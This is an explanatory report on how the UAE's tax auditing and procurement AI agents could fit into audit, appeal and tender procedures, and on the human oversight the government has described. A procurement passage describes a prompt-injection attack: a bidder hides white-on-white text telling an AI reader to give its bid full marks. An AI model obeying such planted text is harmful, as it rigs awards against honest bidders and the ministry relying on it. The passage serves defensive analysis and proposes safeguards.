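- If the taxpayer discloses an error in the fifth year, it has one year from the disclosure.
- If the taxpayer asks for a refund in the fifth year, or later where the law allows it, the FTA has two years from the request. This exception is new in 2026.
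- For tax evasion or failure to register, it has 15 years.

A VAT return for the first quarter of 2027 will therefore normally stay open to audit until the end of March 2032. Auditors rarely have time to recheck old returns without a particular reason. But software could recheck every open return whenever the FTA received new data, so a business might hear about a small error years after making it.

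### Selecting a taxpayer

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Cabinet Decision No. (74) of 2023* (2023), the executive regulation, requires the FTA to consider four things before it decides on an audit: whether the audit is necessary to protect the tax system, the person's duty to comply with tax law, the revenue the FTA expects to collect, and the burden on both sides. Whether to audit is then at the FTA's "sole discretion", and nobody may challenge its decision.

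Software could do much of this weighing. *Artificial Intelligence Agents*, an article from the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), gives the example of a system that selects cases by the likelihood of evasion, the amount at stake and the cost of the audit. These criteria are close to those on the UAE's list. Nothing in the launch text assigns this task to the agent or rules it out.

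If the agent does rank taxpayers, a mistake in the ranking would be hard to detect from outside. CIAT warns that software trained on biased records can select taxpayers unfairly. Suppose auditors spent years visiting small restaurants and found errors in many of their tax returns. An agent trained on those audits would rate restaurants as risky and have little data on the businesses that auditors seldom visited. A restaurant owner could contest the tax bill that followed, but not the decision to audit the restaurant.

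### Giving notice

The FTA must notify the taxpayer at least ten business days before the audit. The notice has to explain what can happen to anyone who obstructs the auditor.

An auditor can arrive unannounced if the FTA has serious grounds to suspect evasion or to believe the audit would be hindered without closing the premises, or if a taxpayer who received notice tries to keep the auditor out. The auditor can then close the premises for up to 72 hours. This requires written consent from the director-general or someone acting for him, and entering a home also requires a permit from the public prosecution.

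An agent could draft an ordinary notice from a template with little risk. Its output might also form part of the "serious grounds" for an unannounced visit, which would be much riskier because a false alarm could shut a shop for three days. No official statement connects the agent with either task.

The date of the notice also affects penalties. A business that discovers it has underpaid by more than AED 10,000 must report the error within 20 business days on a form called a voluntary disclosure. It can usually correct a smaller error in its next return. A business that fails to disclose a known error before it receives notice of an audit commits a separate violation.

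Taxpayers would therefore benefit if the FTA used the agent to ask them about a mismatch before opening an audit. This would be a natural extension of the guidance the FTA already sends on common filing errors, but it has not announced any such use. Deloitte advises businesses to review their tax positions before electronic invoicing gives the FTA details of individual transactions.

### Requesting and examining records

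During the audit, the FTA can inspect the business's premises, documents, electronic records and accounting systems. It can demand information from the business or from anyone else, such as a customer. Auditors can copy documents, take originals and seize goods. Since April 2026 the FTA has also been able to extend how long it keeps seized items, notifying their owner where possible, according to DLA Piper's *UAE issues amendments to the Executive Regulations of the Tax Procedures Law* (2026).

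The taxpayer has the right to ask to see the auditor's identity card, attend any part of the audit that takes place outside the FTA's offices, and get copies of what the auditor takes.

This step best matches "data verification". An agent could extract figures from hundreds of invoices, compare them with the return and list any missing documents. CIAT describes such agents as assistants that cross-check a taxpayer's data against other sources and suggest lines of inquiry. The auditor would still decide which lines to follow. The launch text does not give the agent power to demand a document, enter a building or seize anything.

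The regulation may also restrict where the agent runs. The FTA can share taxpayers' information with another government body only under an agreement that protects confidentiality and defines how that body may use the information. If the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs hosts the agent on GovAI and its staff can see tax records, the FTA probably needs such an agreement, but neither body has published one.

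### Findings, tax assessment and penalties

The FTA must tell the taxpayer the results within ten business days of the end of the audit. Apart from the multi-year limits above, the law doesn't limit how long an ordinary audit may take. The FTA can hold back some refunds while an audit is under way, so if the agent shortens audits, as the government promised, honest businesses would get those refunds sooner.

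If a return is wrong, the FTA issues a tax assessment and notifies the taxpayer within another ten business days. The assessment must show the tax the business reported, the FTA's adjustments, the net amount, the payment date and the reasons. An agent could calculate the adjustments and draft the reasons, but the launch text mentions neither task.

When the FTA can't establish the actual amount, it may use an estimate. This power is discretionary, meaning the FTA can choose between several lawful decisions. If a shop has lost its sales records, for example, an auditor might estimate its sales at AED 600,000 based on its purchases or AED 900,000 based on its bank deposits. Software can calculate both figures, but choosing between them takes judgement. The FTA must amend its estimate if relevant new information appears.

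The FTA issues penalties in a separate decision, which it must send within five business days. The Cabinet sets the amounts, and no administrative penalty may exceed twice the tax in question. Once the FTA has established a violation, working out the penalty is mostly arithmetic, so an agent could easily do it, but deciding whether the violation happened is harder.

Tax evasion can lead to prison. A criminal case can begin only with a written request from the director-general, and the FTA has to prove the evasion. But the taxpayer has to prove that an ordinary return is accurate.

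### An illustration with VAT

In an invented case, a trader declares AED 2,000,000 of sales taxed at 5%, which comes to AED 100,000 of VAT. Its electronic invoices for the same period total AED 2,300,000 before tax. The difference is AED 300,000, so AED 15,000 of VAT seems to be missing.

The auditor asks the trader for an explanation. Invoices for AED 200,000 were for exports, which are zero-rated (taxed at 0% VAT). The trader had also cancelled AED 100,000 of sales in the same period with credit notes, which reverse all or part of an invoice. Subtracting both amounts leaves AED 2,000,000, the amount the trader declared as taxable at 5%, so the trader owes nothing more.

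| Question | What a data match can find | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two totals differ? | Yes, by AED 300,000 | Nothing |
| Were AED 200,000 of the sales exports? | Invoices with a 0% rate and a foreign buyer | Shipping and customs documents |
| Did the trader cancel AED 100,000 of sales? | Credit notes that refer to the original invoices | Proof that the goods came back or never left, and that the customer did not pay |
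| Does the trader owe AED 15,000? | Only that the gap would produce this amount | A judgement on the documents under the VAT rules |

A well-designed check would not have flagged the apparent AED 15,000 gap. Ordinary software could use the tax rates on the invoices to subtract the exports, and the trader's credit notes to subtract the cancellations, before comparing the totals. The gap appears only if the software compares the wrong totals or some of the data is missing.

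But a perfect match would not prove that the return was right. If the trader had sold the AED 200,000 of goods in Dubai and labelled them as exports, the figures would still agree, and AED 10,000 of VAT would be missing. The auditor would have to check the shipping documents to find out whether the goods had been exported.

Those documents might not settle it either. Suppose the invoices list 50 identical crates and the customs record shows 40. The other ten are worth AED 40,000, so AED 2,000 of VAT depends on whether they left in a later shipment, went to a local buyer or never existed. An agent could notice the difference and draft a question, but an auditor would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

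Because the trader bears the burden of proof, the FTA may treat the whole AED 200,000 as ordinary sales and charge AED 10,000 if the trader can't show that any of the goods left the country. The same could happen if the trader supplied the customs record but an AI agent failed to find it in the file and nobody else looked.

If used well, the agent could spare the trader most of this trouble by identifying the 0% rates, matching the credit notes to the invoices and closing the query before anyone sent an audit notice. Most smaller businesses cannot be checked this way until they join the electronic invoicing system in 2027.

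### How automated review can go wrong

The simplest failure is wrong or late data. If the trader's credit notes reach the FTA a day after the agent runs its check, the agent will wrongly flag AED 5,000 of VAT as missing. An invoice sent twice because of a technical fault would also inflate the total. These errors are easy to fix by running the check again, if someone does so before the finding goes into a report.

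Errors in reading documents are harder to spot because they can look like facts about the taxpayer. A shipping document dated 03/04 could be from 3 April or 4 March, which fall in different quarters. An agent could also mistake one company for three if its Arabic name is spelled three ways in English.

Translation adds another risk. Taxpayers must generally submit documents in Arabic, though the FTA may accept English. The law makes taxpayers responsible for any translation they submit and lets the FTA rely on it. That rule does not cover a translation the FTA's own software makes from an English contract. If the software turned "goods may be returned" into "goods were returned", the auditor would need to check the original to catch the error.

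The agent could also read everything correctly but apply the wrong version of the law. An audit in 2027 may cover sales from 2023, so it could need the VAT rules of 2023 and the audit procedures of 2027. PwC's *Significant legislative updates to tax procedures, VAT, and excise tax laws* (2025) describes changes to both the procedures law and the VAT law. The executive regulation on procedures changed the following April, and the government announced changes to the VAT regulation in September, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Announces Amendments to the VAT Executive Regulation* (2026). The FTA can now also issue binding directives. An agent needs all of these texts with their dates, because a model that relies on its training will probably mix them up.

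Specialists make this kind of mistake too. DLA Piper's *UAE Tax Procedures Law changes as per 1 January 2026* (2025) presents the 15-year limit for evasion and failure to register as new, but it was already in the law as amended in 2024. An agent searching the web for the law could easily repeat the error and conclude that an older case was out of time.

Perhaps the most troublesome failure is a well-written finding that the evidence does not support. For example, an agent might write that the trader "failed to declare AED 300,000 of taxable sales and did not provide adequate export documents" without having opened the attachment with the customs records. It should have written "not found" instead of "did not provide". A busy auditor would check that the invoices exceed the declared sales by AED 300,000 and that 5% VAT on this is AED 15,000. Both figures are correct, so the auditor could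 miss the error.

The legal duty to give reasons offers limited protection here, because an AI model can produce fluent reasons for almost any conclusion. It would help if the agent linked every claim to a specific page and the auditor had to open that page before accepting the claim. The government has not said whether the tax auditing agent works this way.

Any of these failures can also favour the taxpayer. An agent that misreads a local delivery as an export will miss an underpayment. The business has no reason to complain, so the FTA would learn about such errors only by having people recheck some of the returns the agent had cleared.

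### Contesting the result

A taxpayer who disagrees with an assessment first goes to the FTA and can then go to an outside committee and, in larger cases, to court. The time limits in the table are in business days, so 40 days is about eight weeks.

| Stage | Taxpayer must apply within | Decision due within | Payment required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the assessment by the FTA (optional) | 40 days | 40 days, plus up to 20 | None |
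| Reconsideration by the FTA | 40 days | 40 days, plus up to 20 | None |
| Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 40 days | 20 days, plus up to 60 | All of the tax |
| Federal court | 40 days | No limit in this law | All of the tax and at least half of the penalties |

Each application period generally starts when the taxpayer receives the decision they want to contest. The FTA and the committee have five more business days to send their decisions. The Cabinet can change the payment requirements, so a taxpayer should check the current amounts before filing.

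A taxpayer can request the optional review only for a tax assessment and its related penalties, but can request reconsideration of other FTA decisions too. The FTA must give reasons for its decision on a reconsideration request. If it misses its deadline, the taxpayer can take the request to the committee.

A trader must ask the FTA to reconsider its own decision before taking a dispute further. No published source shows whether the staff who handle these requests would use the same agent. If they read the agent's summary instead of the trader's documents, they could miss the customs records again.

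The committee is the first stage outside the FTA. It consists of a member of the judiciary, who chairs it, and two registered tax experts. Its decision is final if the tax and penalties come to AED 100,000 or less. Above that, either the taxpayer or the FTA can appeal to a federal court. For the court stage, the taxpayer can cover the required half of the penalties with cash or a bank guarantee.

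The dispute in the illustration would almost certainly end at the committee. The trader would have to pay the AED 15,000 it doesn't owe before the committee would accept its objection. If it skipped the optional review and filed each application as soon as it could, the two stages might take up to 150 business days, or about seven months. Some businesses would reasonably decide that AED 15,000 isn't worth the trouble, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the agent's findings were right.

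### Whether the taxpayer would see the agent's part

After the audit, the taxpayer has 20 business days to ask for the documents, data and information on which the FTA based its assessment. The FTA must supply them within ten business days. If the assessment arrived with the audit results, a taxpayer who waits until the last day to ask may have only about two weeks left to prepare a request for reconsideration.

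The FTA does not have to release anything that would reveal its internal correspondence or decisions, or confidential information about someone else. It can also leave out documents that the taxpayer could already have, as long as it identifies them. The 2023 regulation has no specific rule for AI output, so it is uncertain what an agent's work would count as.

The trader could probably get the list of invoices behind the AED 300,000 gap, because the assessment rests on it. A score that put the trader at the top of an audit list looks more like an internal decision, and the FTA could probably withhold it. It is less clear whether the FTA could withhold an agent's draft report. If the auditor copied the draft into the findings, the trader would see the text but might not know that software wrote it. The instructions that staff gave the agent and its record of which files it opened would be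 the most useful evidence that it had missed the customs records, but the FTA could argue that these are internal too.

An assessment does not have to state that AI helped prepare it. The December decree-law may change this. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the law deals with transparency and individual rights, which could make it harder for the FTA to leave an agent's part in an audit out of the file.

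## How a federal purchase works and where the procurement agent fits

Federal entities buy goods and services under *Federal Law No. (11) of 2023 On Procurement in the Federal Government*, which makes an openly advertised tender the normal method. *Cabinet Resolution No. (122) of 2024* sets out the procedure, and a Ministry of Finance guide fixes many of the monetary thresholds at which the rules change.

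The UAE Ministry of Finance launched the current procurement guide in February 2025 (*Ministry of Finance Launches the Procurement Federal Procedures Guide*, 2025). Most of the amounts below come from the ministry's previous manual, *دليل إجراءات المشتريات الرقمية للحكومة الاتحادية*. The new guide updated the criteria for judging bids and revised the approval limits, so some of these amounts may have changed.

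The law excludes some federal spending, including construction, medicines, defence and purchases for embassies. Independent federal authorities, which run their own budgets, may also use their own purchasing systems and approval limits. A procurement agent that worked only inside the Ministry of Finance's platform would therefore miss much of what the federal government buys.

### Need, budget and approval

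Suppose a ministry wants a company to sort and scan its paper archive, and expects to pay about AED 4.5 million.

First, the department that needs the work gets it into the ministry's annual procurement plan. The procurement unit helps estimate the cost, using past prices or asking possible suppliers, and the finance unit confirms that the budget can cover it.

The department then submits a purchase request, and someone other than the person who started the purchase must approve it. The Delegation of Authority Matrix lists what each official can approve and up to what amount. Staff may not split a purchase into smaller ones to stay below a limit.

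An agent that reads every purchase request could help enforce that last rule. For example, it could match two orders of AED 45,000 for the same chairs in the same week, which look harmless when reviewed separately.

### Choosing how to buy

The procurement unit must first check the Federal Procurement Catalogue, a list of products and services at prices the Ministry of Finance has already negotiated. If the catalogue has what the department needs, the entity generally has to buy it there. It compares the listed suppliers on technical quality, picks the best match and sends a purchase order.

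No catalogue entry covers the archive, so the ministry has to choose another method:

- A public tender is open to every supplier that has registered and been accepted on the system. The older manual used tenders for purchases above AED 50,000.
- A limited tender is open only to suppliers that have passed a check of their finances, experience and technical ability. Entities must run this check for large, strategic, complex or expensive projects.
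- A blanket agreement fixes a supplier's prices for a period, so that entities can place repeated orders, for example for repairs.
- A direct order goes to one supplier without competition, even though others exist. A sole-source purchase does the same when there is no acceptable alternative. Both need a written justification, and poor planning doesn't count as one.
- For purchases of up to AED 50,000, the department can do the buying itself under the older manual, without the procurement unit.

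The ministry chooses a public tender for the archive.

### The Digital Procurement Platform

Most of the federal purchasing process happens on the Digital Procurement Platform, which the Ministry of Finance introduced in 2021. Suppliers use it to register, find tenders, submit bids and sign contracts. Federal entities use it to order from the catalogue, check budgets, run online auctions and track orders.

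The catalogue grew from 6,000 items to 120,000 in the platform's first three years, and 33 federal entities had registered by January 2024, as حلمي (2024) reported in *10 آلاف شركة صغيرة ومتوسطة في سجل موردي الحكومة الاتحادية*. The following month, the UAE Ministry of Finance reported in *Ministry of Finance Launches Expanded Digital Procurement Platform Catalogue* (2024) that the catalogue had 230 suppliers and that buying through it had cut the average purchase from 60 days to six minutes, and from 11 steps to three.

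The six-minute figure applies only to catalogue orders. It presumably excludes the months the ministry spent negotiating prices with suppliers, and may also exclude the technical comparison. A tender takes much longer, because bidders alone get at least 15 business days. When the UAE Ministry of Finance repeated the six-minute figure in February 2025, it credited the platform in general, which makes the figure seem to cover tenders as well.

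In the February 2025 figures, the catalogue still had 120,000 items, but its suppliers had increased to more than 300. The ministry also counted 5,800 suppliers in the federal registry. حلمي had reported more than 10,000 registered companies a year earlier, so the two totals probably cover different groups. One may include registered companies that the ministry has not yet accepted, which can look at tenders but can't bid.

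Gulf Today reported in July 2024 that the ministry projected savings of AED 31.1 million for that year. The report attributed a 44% saving to more efficient use of money and staff. Seven months later the ministry still described a 44% improvement as "expected", and it has not explained how it would measure the improvement.

### Tender, award and payment

The ministry advertises the archive tender on the platform. The announcement has to describe the work, the main contract terms and the criteria for judging bids, with the weight of each. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond, which the ministry can extend to 30. If a supplier asks a question, the ministry must send the question and its answer to all bidders without revealing who asked.

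Staff then score the bids only on the announced criteria, which can include price, running costs, delivery time, experience and "innovation". Before excluding a bid for its low price, staff have to discuss the price with the supplier and ask for a breakdown of its costs. They can exclude the bid only if they still doubt that the supplier could do the work.

For contracts above a value set in the guide, the ministry must also negotiate. It can do this through an online reverse auction, in which suppliers undercut one another until nobody offers a lower price or time runs out.

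The procurement unit recommends a winner, and the officials named in the matrix approve the award. Under the older manual, awards above AED 10 million go to a procurement committee of five to eight people, chaired by a senior official. Members approve awards by responding to notifications in the procurement system.

After the award, the ministry has 10 business days to send the winning company a standard contract. The company then has 15 to sign it, and the ministry has another 15 to countersign. Once the company has done the work, the system checks that the purchase order, the record of receipt and the invoice match, and the ministry pays on the terms in the contract.

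| Step | Who approves | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | Finance unit confirms the budget; the head of procurement approves changes | Estimate needs and prices from past orders |
| Purchase request | Official named in the matrix | Search the catalogue and fill in the request |
| Tender documents | Officials responsible under the ministry's procedures | Draft the description of the work and find gaps |
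| Excluding a bidder | Procurement committee for purchases in its remit, otherwise the procurement unit | List missing documents and possible grounds |
| Award | Officials named in the matrix, or the committee for large contracts | Extract figures, compare bids and draft the recommendation |
| Contract | Signatories of the ministry and the supplier | Fill in the standard contract |
| Payment | Officials named in the matrix, after staff confirm receipt | Explain why an invoice and an order differ |

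The last column is a list of plausible uses. The government has not confirmed that the procurement agent does any of them.

### What "sourcing procedures" could cover

According to the launch text, the agent "streamlines" sourcing procedures. The Ministry of Finance uses "sourcing" to mean a large part of a purchase. The sourcing chapter in the older manual covers gathering requirements, asking for proposals, negotiating, running auctions and making the award. Later chapters cover contracts and payments.

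If the government used the word in this sense, the agent could be involved from the first description of the archive work to the choice of company, but not in payment. The launch text may not have used the word in its technical sense, though.

The manual also sets time targets, which help show how much of the process an agent could speed up. Staff have 10 business days to prepare the tender documents, 5 for the technical evaluation, 5 for the financial evaluation, 15 for negotiation and 5 to draw up the contract. With the 15 days suppliers have to respond, the total is 55 business days, or 11 weeks, if the steps run one after another and nobody waits for an approval.

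Even if an agent prepared the documents, evaluated the bids and drafted the contract instantly, it would save only 25 of those 55 days. It can't shorten the time suppliers get to write their bids, and negotiation depends on people at other companies. So the agent might make a tender about twice as fast, a much smaller improvement than the change from 60 days to six minutes.

The procurement agent could help more with small purchases than with large ones, since an entity makes many small purchases and each takes up staff time. Procurement was one of the priority areas in the government's 90-day sprint.

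### The AI that the platform already had

The platform had AI functions before the May 2026 launch. At GITEX in October 2025, the Ministry of Finance showed AI that performs procurement tasks on behalf of users and guides them through the process step by step, according to Dubai Protocol's *Maktoum bin Mohammed reviews UAE Ministry of Finance’s digital initiatives* (2025). The description doesn't name the tasks, which could be as simple as finding a catalogue item and filling in a request, or much more ambitious.

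The ministry also showed FinPolicyX, a generative AI tool that answers government entities' questions about financial laws and policies. A procurement agent would need similar information to tell a department whether it may place a direct order.

The October function may be an early version of the May one, because software that carries out tasks for a user is close to what the government now calls an agent. This is perhaps the simplest explanation, since the platform already has the users, the catalogue and the bids, but the government has not said that the two are connected.

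Procurement rules allow such software. The Cabinet's resolution directs procurement units to adopt "available digital tools", and the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Government Procurement Procedures Guide* lists digital technologies and AI among its principles, alongside fairness and accountability. Because neither the law nor the resolution has separate rules for AI that helps run a tender, the December decree-law's requirement for human review of AI recommendations is important here.

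### How a misread number could change the winner

Federal tenders reward suppliers for contributing to the UAE economy as well as for a low price. A supplier can obtain an In-Country Value (ICV) certificate, which scores its contribution as a percentage, counting, for example, local manufacturing, investment and jobs for Emiratis.

The older manual gives these weights for purchases below AED 5 million:

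| Criterion | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 45% | 37% |
| Price | 30% | 38% |
| ICV score | 25% | 25% |

The newspaper Al Khaleej reported in August 2025 that the ICV share could reach 25%, so the weight seems to be unchanged under the new guide.

In this invented example, two companies bid for the archive contract. Bidder A asks for AED 4.0 million and has an ICV score of 20%, while Bidder B asks for AED 4.2 million and has a score of 60%. Both get 80 out of 100 for technical quality. The example assumes that the lowest price earns all 30 price points, that each other bid earns 30 times the lowest price divided by its own price, and that the ICV percentage converts directly into points. Neither company qualifies for the 10% bonus for small and medium-sized businesses.

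| | Technical | Price | ICV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 36.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Bidder B | 36.0 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 79.6 |
| Bidder B, if the agent reads 60% as 6% | 36.0 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 66.1 |

B should win by 8.6 points. With one digit missing, it loses by 4.9.

The mistake also saves the ministry AED 200,000, so anyone checking the spending is unlikely to notice it. B loses an AED 4.2 million contract, and the government loses the local benefit it was willing to pay for.

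The same mistake could do more damage in purchases above AED 5 million. Under the older manual, bidders first have to pass a technical evaluation. The ministry then ranks those that pass by ICV score alone, and only the top three go on to negotiation or a reverse auction. If B bid against four companies with scores between 20% and 50%, it would rank first with a score of 60%, but a score of 6% would put it last and eliminate it before anyone discussed its price.

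A certificate is easy to misread because its calculation involves several percentages. For a manufacturer, the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology's *ICV Formula* gives 50% of the weight to manufacturing costs, 25% to investment, 15% to the employment of Emiratis and 10% to the contribution of foreign staff, plus small bonuses. An agent that reads the supporting pages could mistake one of these numbers for the final score. It could also accept an expired certificate or one that belongs to a sister company with a similar name.

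The best protection is to avoid using an AI model to read the certificate. The body that issued it could send the score to the platform as a number, which ordinary software could enter directly into the calculation. Otherwise, an employee can compare the score on the certificate with the one on the screen, which takes a few seconds per bidder.

### Other ways a purchase could go wrong

A tender can be unfair before anyone bids. If the ministry asks an agent to describe the archive work, the agent will probably start from the last similar contract. That contract may require a particular model of scanner, or experience of three earlier projects for federal ministries, which only the current supplier has. If the agent copies the requirement, the other companies won't bid, and the tender will be unfair even if every later step is done correctly.

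People also write specifications like this, sometimes on purpose, but one employee affects only a few tenders. An agent that all ministries share could put the same requirement into hundreds.

Under the rules, a small or medium-sized business can ask the procurement unit before the award to review requirements that unjustifiably restrict its ability to compete. Any bidder can also complain about decisions the ministry makes before the award. Both protections depend on a supplier noticing the problem and being willing to risk upsetting the ministry it wants to sell to.

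An agent could also weaken the control on purchases made without competition. Requiring a written justification for a direct order works partly because writing one takes effort. If software can produce a persuasive page in seconds, approvers will see more of these requests and will be less able to judge from the writing whether the reason is real. Under the older manual, justifications for single-supplier contracts above AED 1 million go to the procurement committee, but those for smaller contracts get less attention.

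Bidders might also try to manipulate the agent. A company could put white text on a white page of its proposal, telling any AI that reads the file to give the bid full technical marks. Staff wouldn't see the text, but software that converts the file to plain text would extract it. AI models receive their instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text, and they sometimes follow an instruction that comes from a document. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

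No procurement rule mentions hidden text, but the resolution bans practices that undermine the integrity of a purchase, which should cover it. The penalties are a fine of up to 10% of a year's revenue under the contract, or of the contract's total value if it lasts less than a year, and a ban from federal tenders for at least five years. These penalties may not deter a company that thinks nobody will check for hidden text.

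It would be safer to limit what a successful attack can achieve. An agent that only copies prices and dates into a form can do less harm than one that awards marks. Staff can also compare the text the software extracted with the page as a person sees it, and any difference would be a good reason to look more closely at the bidder.

The agent can also leak bids, because it has to read both A's and B's to compare them. If the ministry also uses it to draft messages to suppliers, and B asks whether its price is competitive, the draft might mention that a rival offered AED 4.0 million. Bidders can see competing prices in a reverse auction, but before that stage the information would be very valuable to B. A's technical plan would be valuable too, and B should never see it.

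Leaks could also happen between tenders. An agent that stores A's profit margin from last year could use it when drafting next year's tender for another ministry, and part of it could end up in a public document.

The law requires federal entities to protect suppliers' confidential information, including profit margins and innovations. They can disclose it only in limited cases, such as when the supplier consents in writing, a court orders it or an auditor needs it. It is unclear whether sending a bid to an outside company's AI model counts as disclosure. The simplest precaution is to give the software that writes to suppliers no access to bids.

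The resolution's definition of a conflict of interest covers the interests of employees, who must declare for each purchase whether they or their relatives could gain from it. It does not cover the interests of a company that supplies the procurement agent and also bids for government contracts, even though the company's software could then help to judge its own bid. FedAI partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, for example, could bid for federal technology contracts.

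The older manual's guidance on buying AI recommends a committee of about five AI specialists, consultation with the staff who will use the system, a check against data protection law, and introduction in stages, with the option to stop at any stage. If a company supplied the procurement agent, the entity that bought it should have followed these steps, but there is no public record that it did.

### How a losing supplier can complain

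A supplier that loses a tender can ask the ministry why and can file a formal complaint, which the rules call a grievance. The deadlines make it hard to ask why before filing the grievance.

The ministry must notify all bidders of the award. If B asks for reasons, the ministry has ten business days to reply, and the reply should cover the strengths and weaknesses of B's bid. But under the resolution, B has only five business days from the award decision to complain. The complaint deadline could pass a week before B learns that the ministry scored its ICV certificate at 6%. Nothing in the law or the resolution extends that deadline while a supplier waits for an explanation.

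The deadline may be even shorter. In its English translation, the law gives five "working days" for complaints about earlier decisions but five "days" for complaints about the award. If the ministry makes the award on a Monday, five working days end on the following Monday but five calendar days end on Saturday, so a careful supplier would file by Friday.

B sends its complaint to the grievance committee of the ministry that rejected its bid. The minister or other head of the entity appoints the committee, which must be neutral and independent. The committee can ask an employee who had no part in the tender, or an outside specialist, to review the records and question the staff. If an agent read the bids, the specialist would need to see the figures it extracted as well as the final scores.

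The committee generally has five business days to decide and five more to notify the supplier, although the resolution allows it ten days to decide complaints about steps before the award. If the committee doesn't answer in time, the complaint fails. If it agrees with B, it can recommend that the ministry evaluate the bids again. Neither text requires the ministry to wait before it signs a contract with A.

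The committee's decision is final. Unlike the tax rules, the procurement rules give a losing bidder no further appeal to an outside body. Suppliers that already have a contract, however, can generally take disputes about it to the federal courts.

The ministry can withhold its reasons from losing bidders in an emergency, on security grounds, or when it has a direct mandate to choose a particular supplier for strategic reasons. Publishing the award is optional. If the ministry does publish it, the notice has to include the winner's name and the criteria, but it doesn't have to include the bidders' scores.

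B doesn't know A's price or ICV score, so it can't prove within five days that it should have won. It can still file a complaint with its certificate attached and ask the committee to check whether the ministry used 60%. If the ministry recorded the figure the agent read, that check should take a few minutes.

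## What human review the UAE has described

By early December 2026, the UAE had not published any account of how people check the work of the tax auditing agent or the procurement agent. It had made only general statements about AI in the federal government. In April the prime minister spoke of systems that make decisions autonomously. In December the government announced a decree-law that requires people to oversee such systems, though it probably does not require them to approve every output.

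"Human oversight" can mean any arrangement in which people supervise an AI system. An auditor might approve every finding before it goes out, a team might recheck one finding in fifty, or someone might only watch a screen and step in when an alarm goes off. Most of the official statements would be consistent with any of these.

### Statements from April to September

When Sheikh Mohammed announced "autonomous execution and decision-making" in April, he did not mention a person who reviews or approves anything. He also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", according to the Dubai Media Office, and supporting a decision normally means that someone else makes it. But he expected AI to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time" as well, so software would do some of the checking.

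The language was just as strong on 12 May, eight days before the launch, when he reviewed the programme's progress. Middle East AI News' *PM reviews UAE government's Agentic AI project progress* (2026) summarised the goal as systems that make decisions "independently, without human intervention".

The launch text of 20 May described a much smaller role for the two agents but included no review step. If an agent supports a team, someone on the team presumably finishes the job, but that person could read the agent's work closely or click "accept" without reading it.

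In June the government described how it would oversee the 90-day sprint in which 50 federal entities developed agents. According to Middle East AI News, the government would monitor each entity regularly, under an oversight model meant to "maintain delivery momentum". This monitoring covers whether entities launch their agents on time, not whether the agents work correctly.

The phrase "human leads, AI enables" dates from August. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes it to Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of cabinet affairs for strategic affairs, and calls it the core principle of a workshop for federal officials. It is the clearest official statement before December that people should be in charge.

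It is still hard to apply to an audit, because an auditor who signs each finding and a director who sets the agent's goals and reads a monthly summary would both count as leading. The workshop was also about the programme's strategic track, which covers matters such as policy, foresight and government performance. It presented "task classification frameworks", which might sort tasks by how much a person has to do, but ANI doesn't explain what they classify.

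In September, Sheikh Mansour said the project should develop people "able to lead this transformation efficiently and responsibly", TAG 91.1 reported. He too was talking about people leading the programme, not checking its results.

### The Agent Control Tower

The government's most specific idea for supervising agents is an "Agent Control Tower". Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) reported on 15 October that the UAE had revealed the tower for the first time, as a way to track the decisions of AI systems. According to the report, Al Olama, the AI minister, explained how it works and described a balanced approach that combines wider use of agentic AI with strong governance and protection for individuals.

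The fullest description comes from Faisal's article on the strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November. He reports that agents will run under a control tower that AI systems and human reviewers audit continuously. No official source for this has been found, and Gokulan, who also lists the strategy's targets, doesn't mention a tower. The name "control tower" almost certainly comes from the government, since the minister was discussing the tower six weeks earlier, but Faisal's article is the only source found for the continuous audit.

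It is also unclear what the reviewers audit. Taken literally, Faisal's sentence means that they audit the tower, which would involve checking that the monitoring system works. He may have meant that they use the tower to audit the agents, by reviewing what the agents did.

The comparison with an airport leaves open how much control people would have. Air traffic controllers watch many aircraft without flying them, so one official might watch dozens of agents. But pilots also need the tower's clearance to take off, and agents could likewise need a person's approval for certain actions, such as sending a business a tax assessment.

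Continuous monitoring is good at catching some failures. If the tax auditing agent normally queries 200 returns a day and one morning queries 3,000, monitoring should detect the jump quickly, and somebody can stop the agent before the letters go out. Monitoring would be much worse at catching a single finding that wrongly accuses a trader of withholding export documents, because that finding looks like the correct ones and somebody has to open the customs file to see the error.

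The government has not said whether the tower is running, who staffs it, whether its staff can stop an agent, or whether either of the May agents is connected to it. Faisal links the tower to the strategy's target for secure government infrastructure, so the tower might not cover agents that run elsewhere.

### The rules between May and December

The government launched the two agents more than six months before it announced the decree-law. No published rule from those months is known to have required a person to check an agent's work.

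The law firm HSF Kramer reported in mid-2026 that the UAE had no AI-specific legislation, only guidelines. It lists an AI ethics guide from December 2022 and a guideline on adopting AI in government services from March 2023. The second was meant to raise awareness and collect examples of use, so it did more to encourage AI use than to control it. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the government, adds aims such as safety, transparency and accountability. These aims are reasonable, but they don't specify what an auditor should check, such as whether to open an attached document.

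The Cabinet's April guide for digital government projects is more practical. It emphasises feasibility studies and pilots, according to the Dubai Media Office, so an entity that followed it would have tested its agent on a small scale first. But the Cabinet approved the guide less than four weeks before the launch, when the two agents were probably almost finished. The government has not published pilot results for either one.

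On 18 May the Cabinet adopted its framework for introducing agentic AI and approved training for 80,000 federal employees. GovCon Exec, a trade publication, reports that the training has five categories and covers everyone from ministers to new staff. The Cabinet also approved a separate policy on AI in healthcare, but no equivalent for tax or procurement has been found.

The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which the government created in June, could have filled the gap. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists setting AI standards and "ensuring compliance across federal entities" among its duties. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) describes AI oversight as part of its role. The authority therefore has to both promote and oversee agentic AI in government.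 By early December, it was not known to have issued a standard on reviewing an agent's output.

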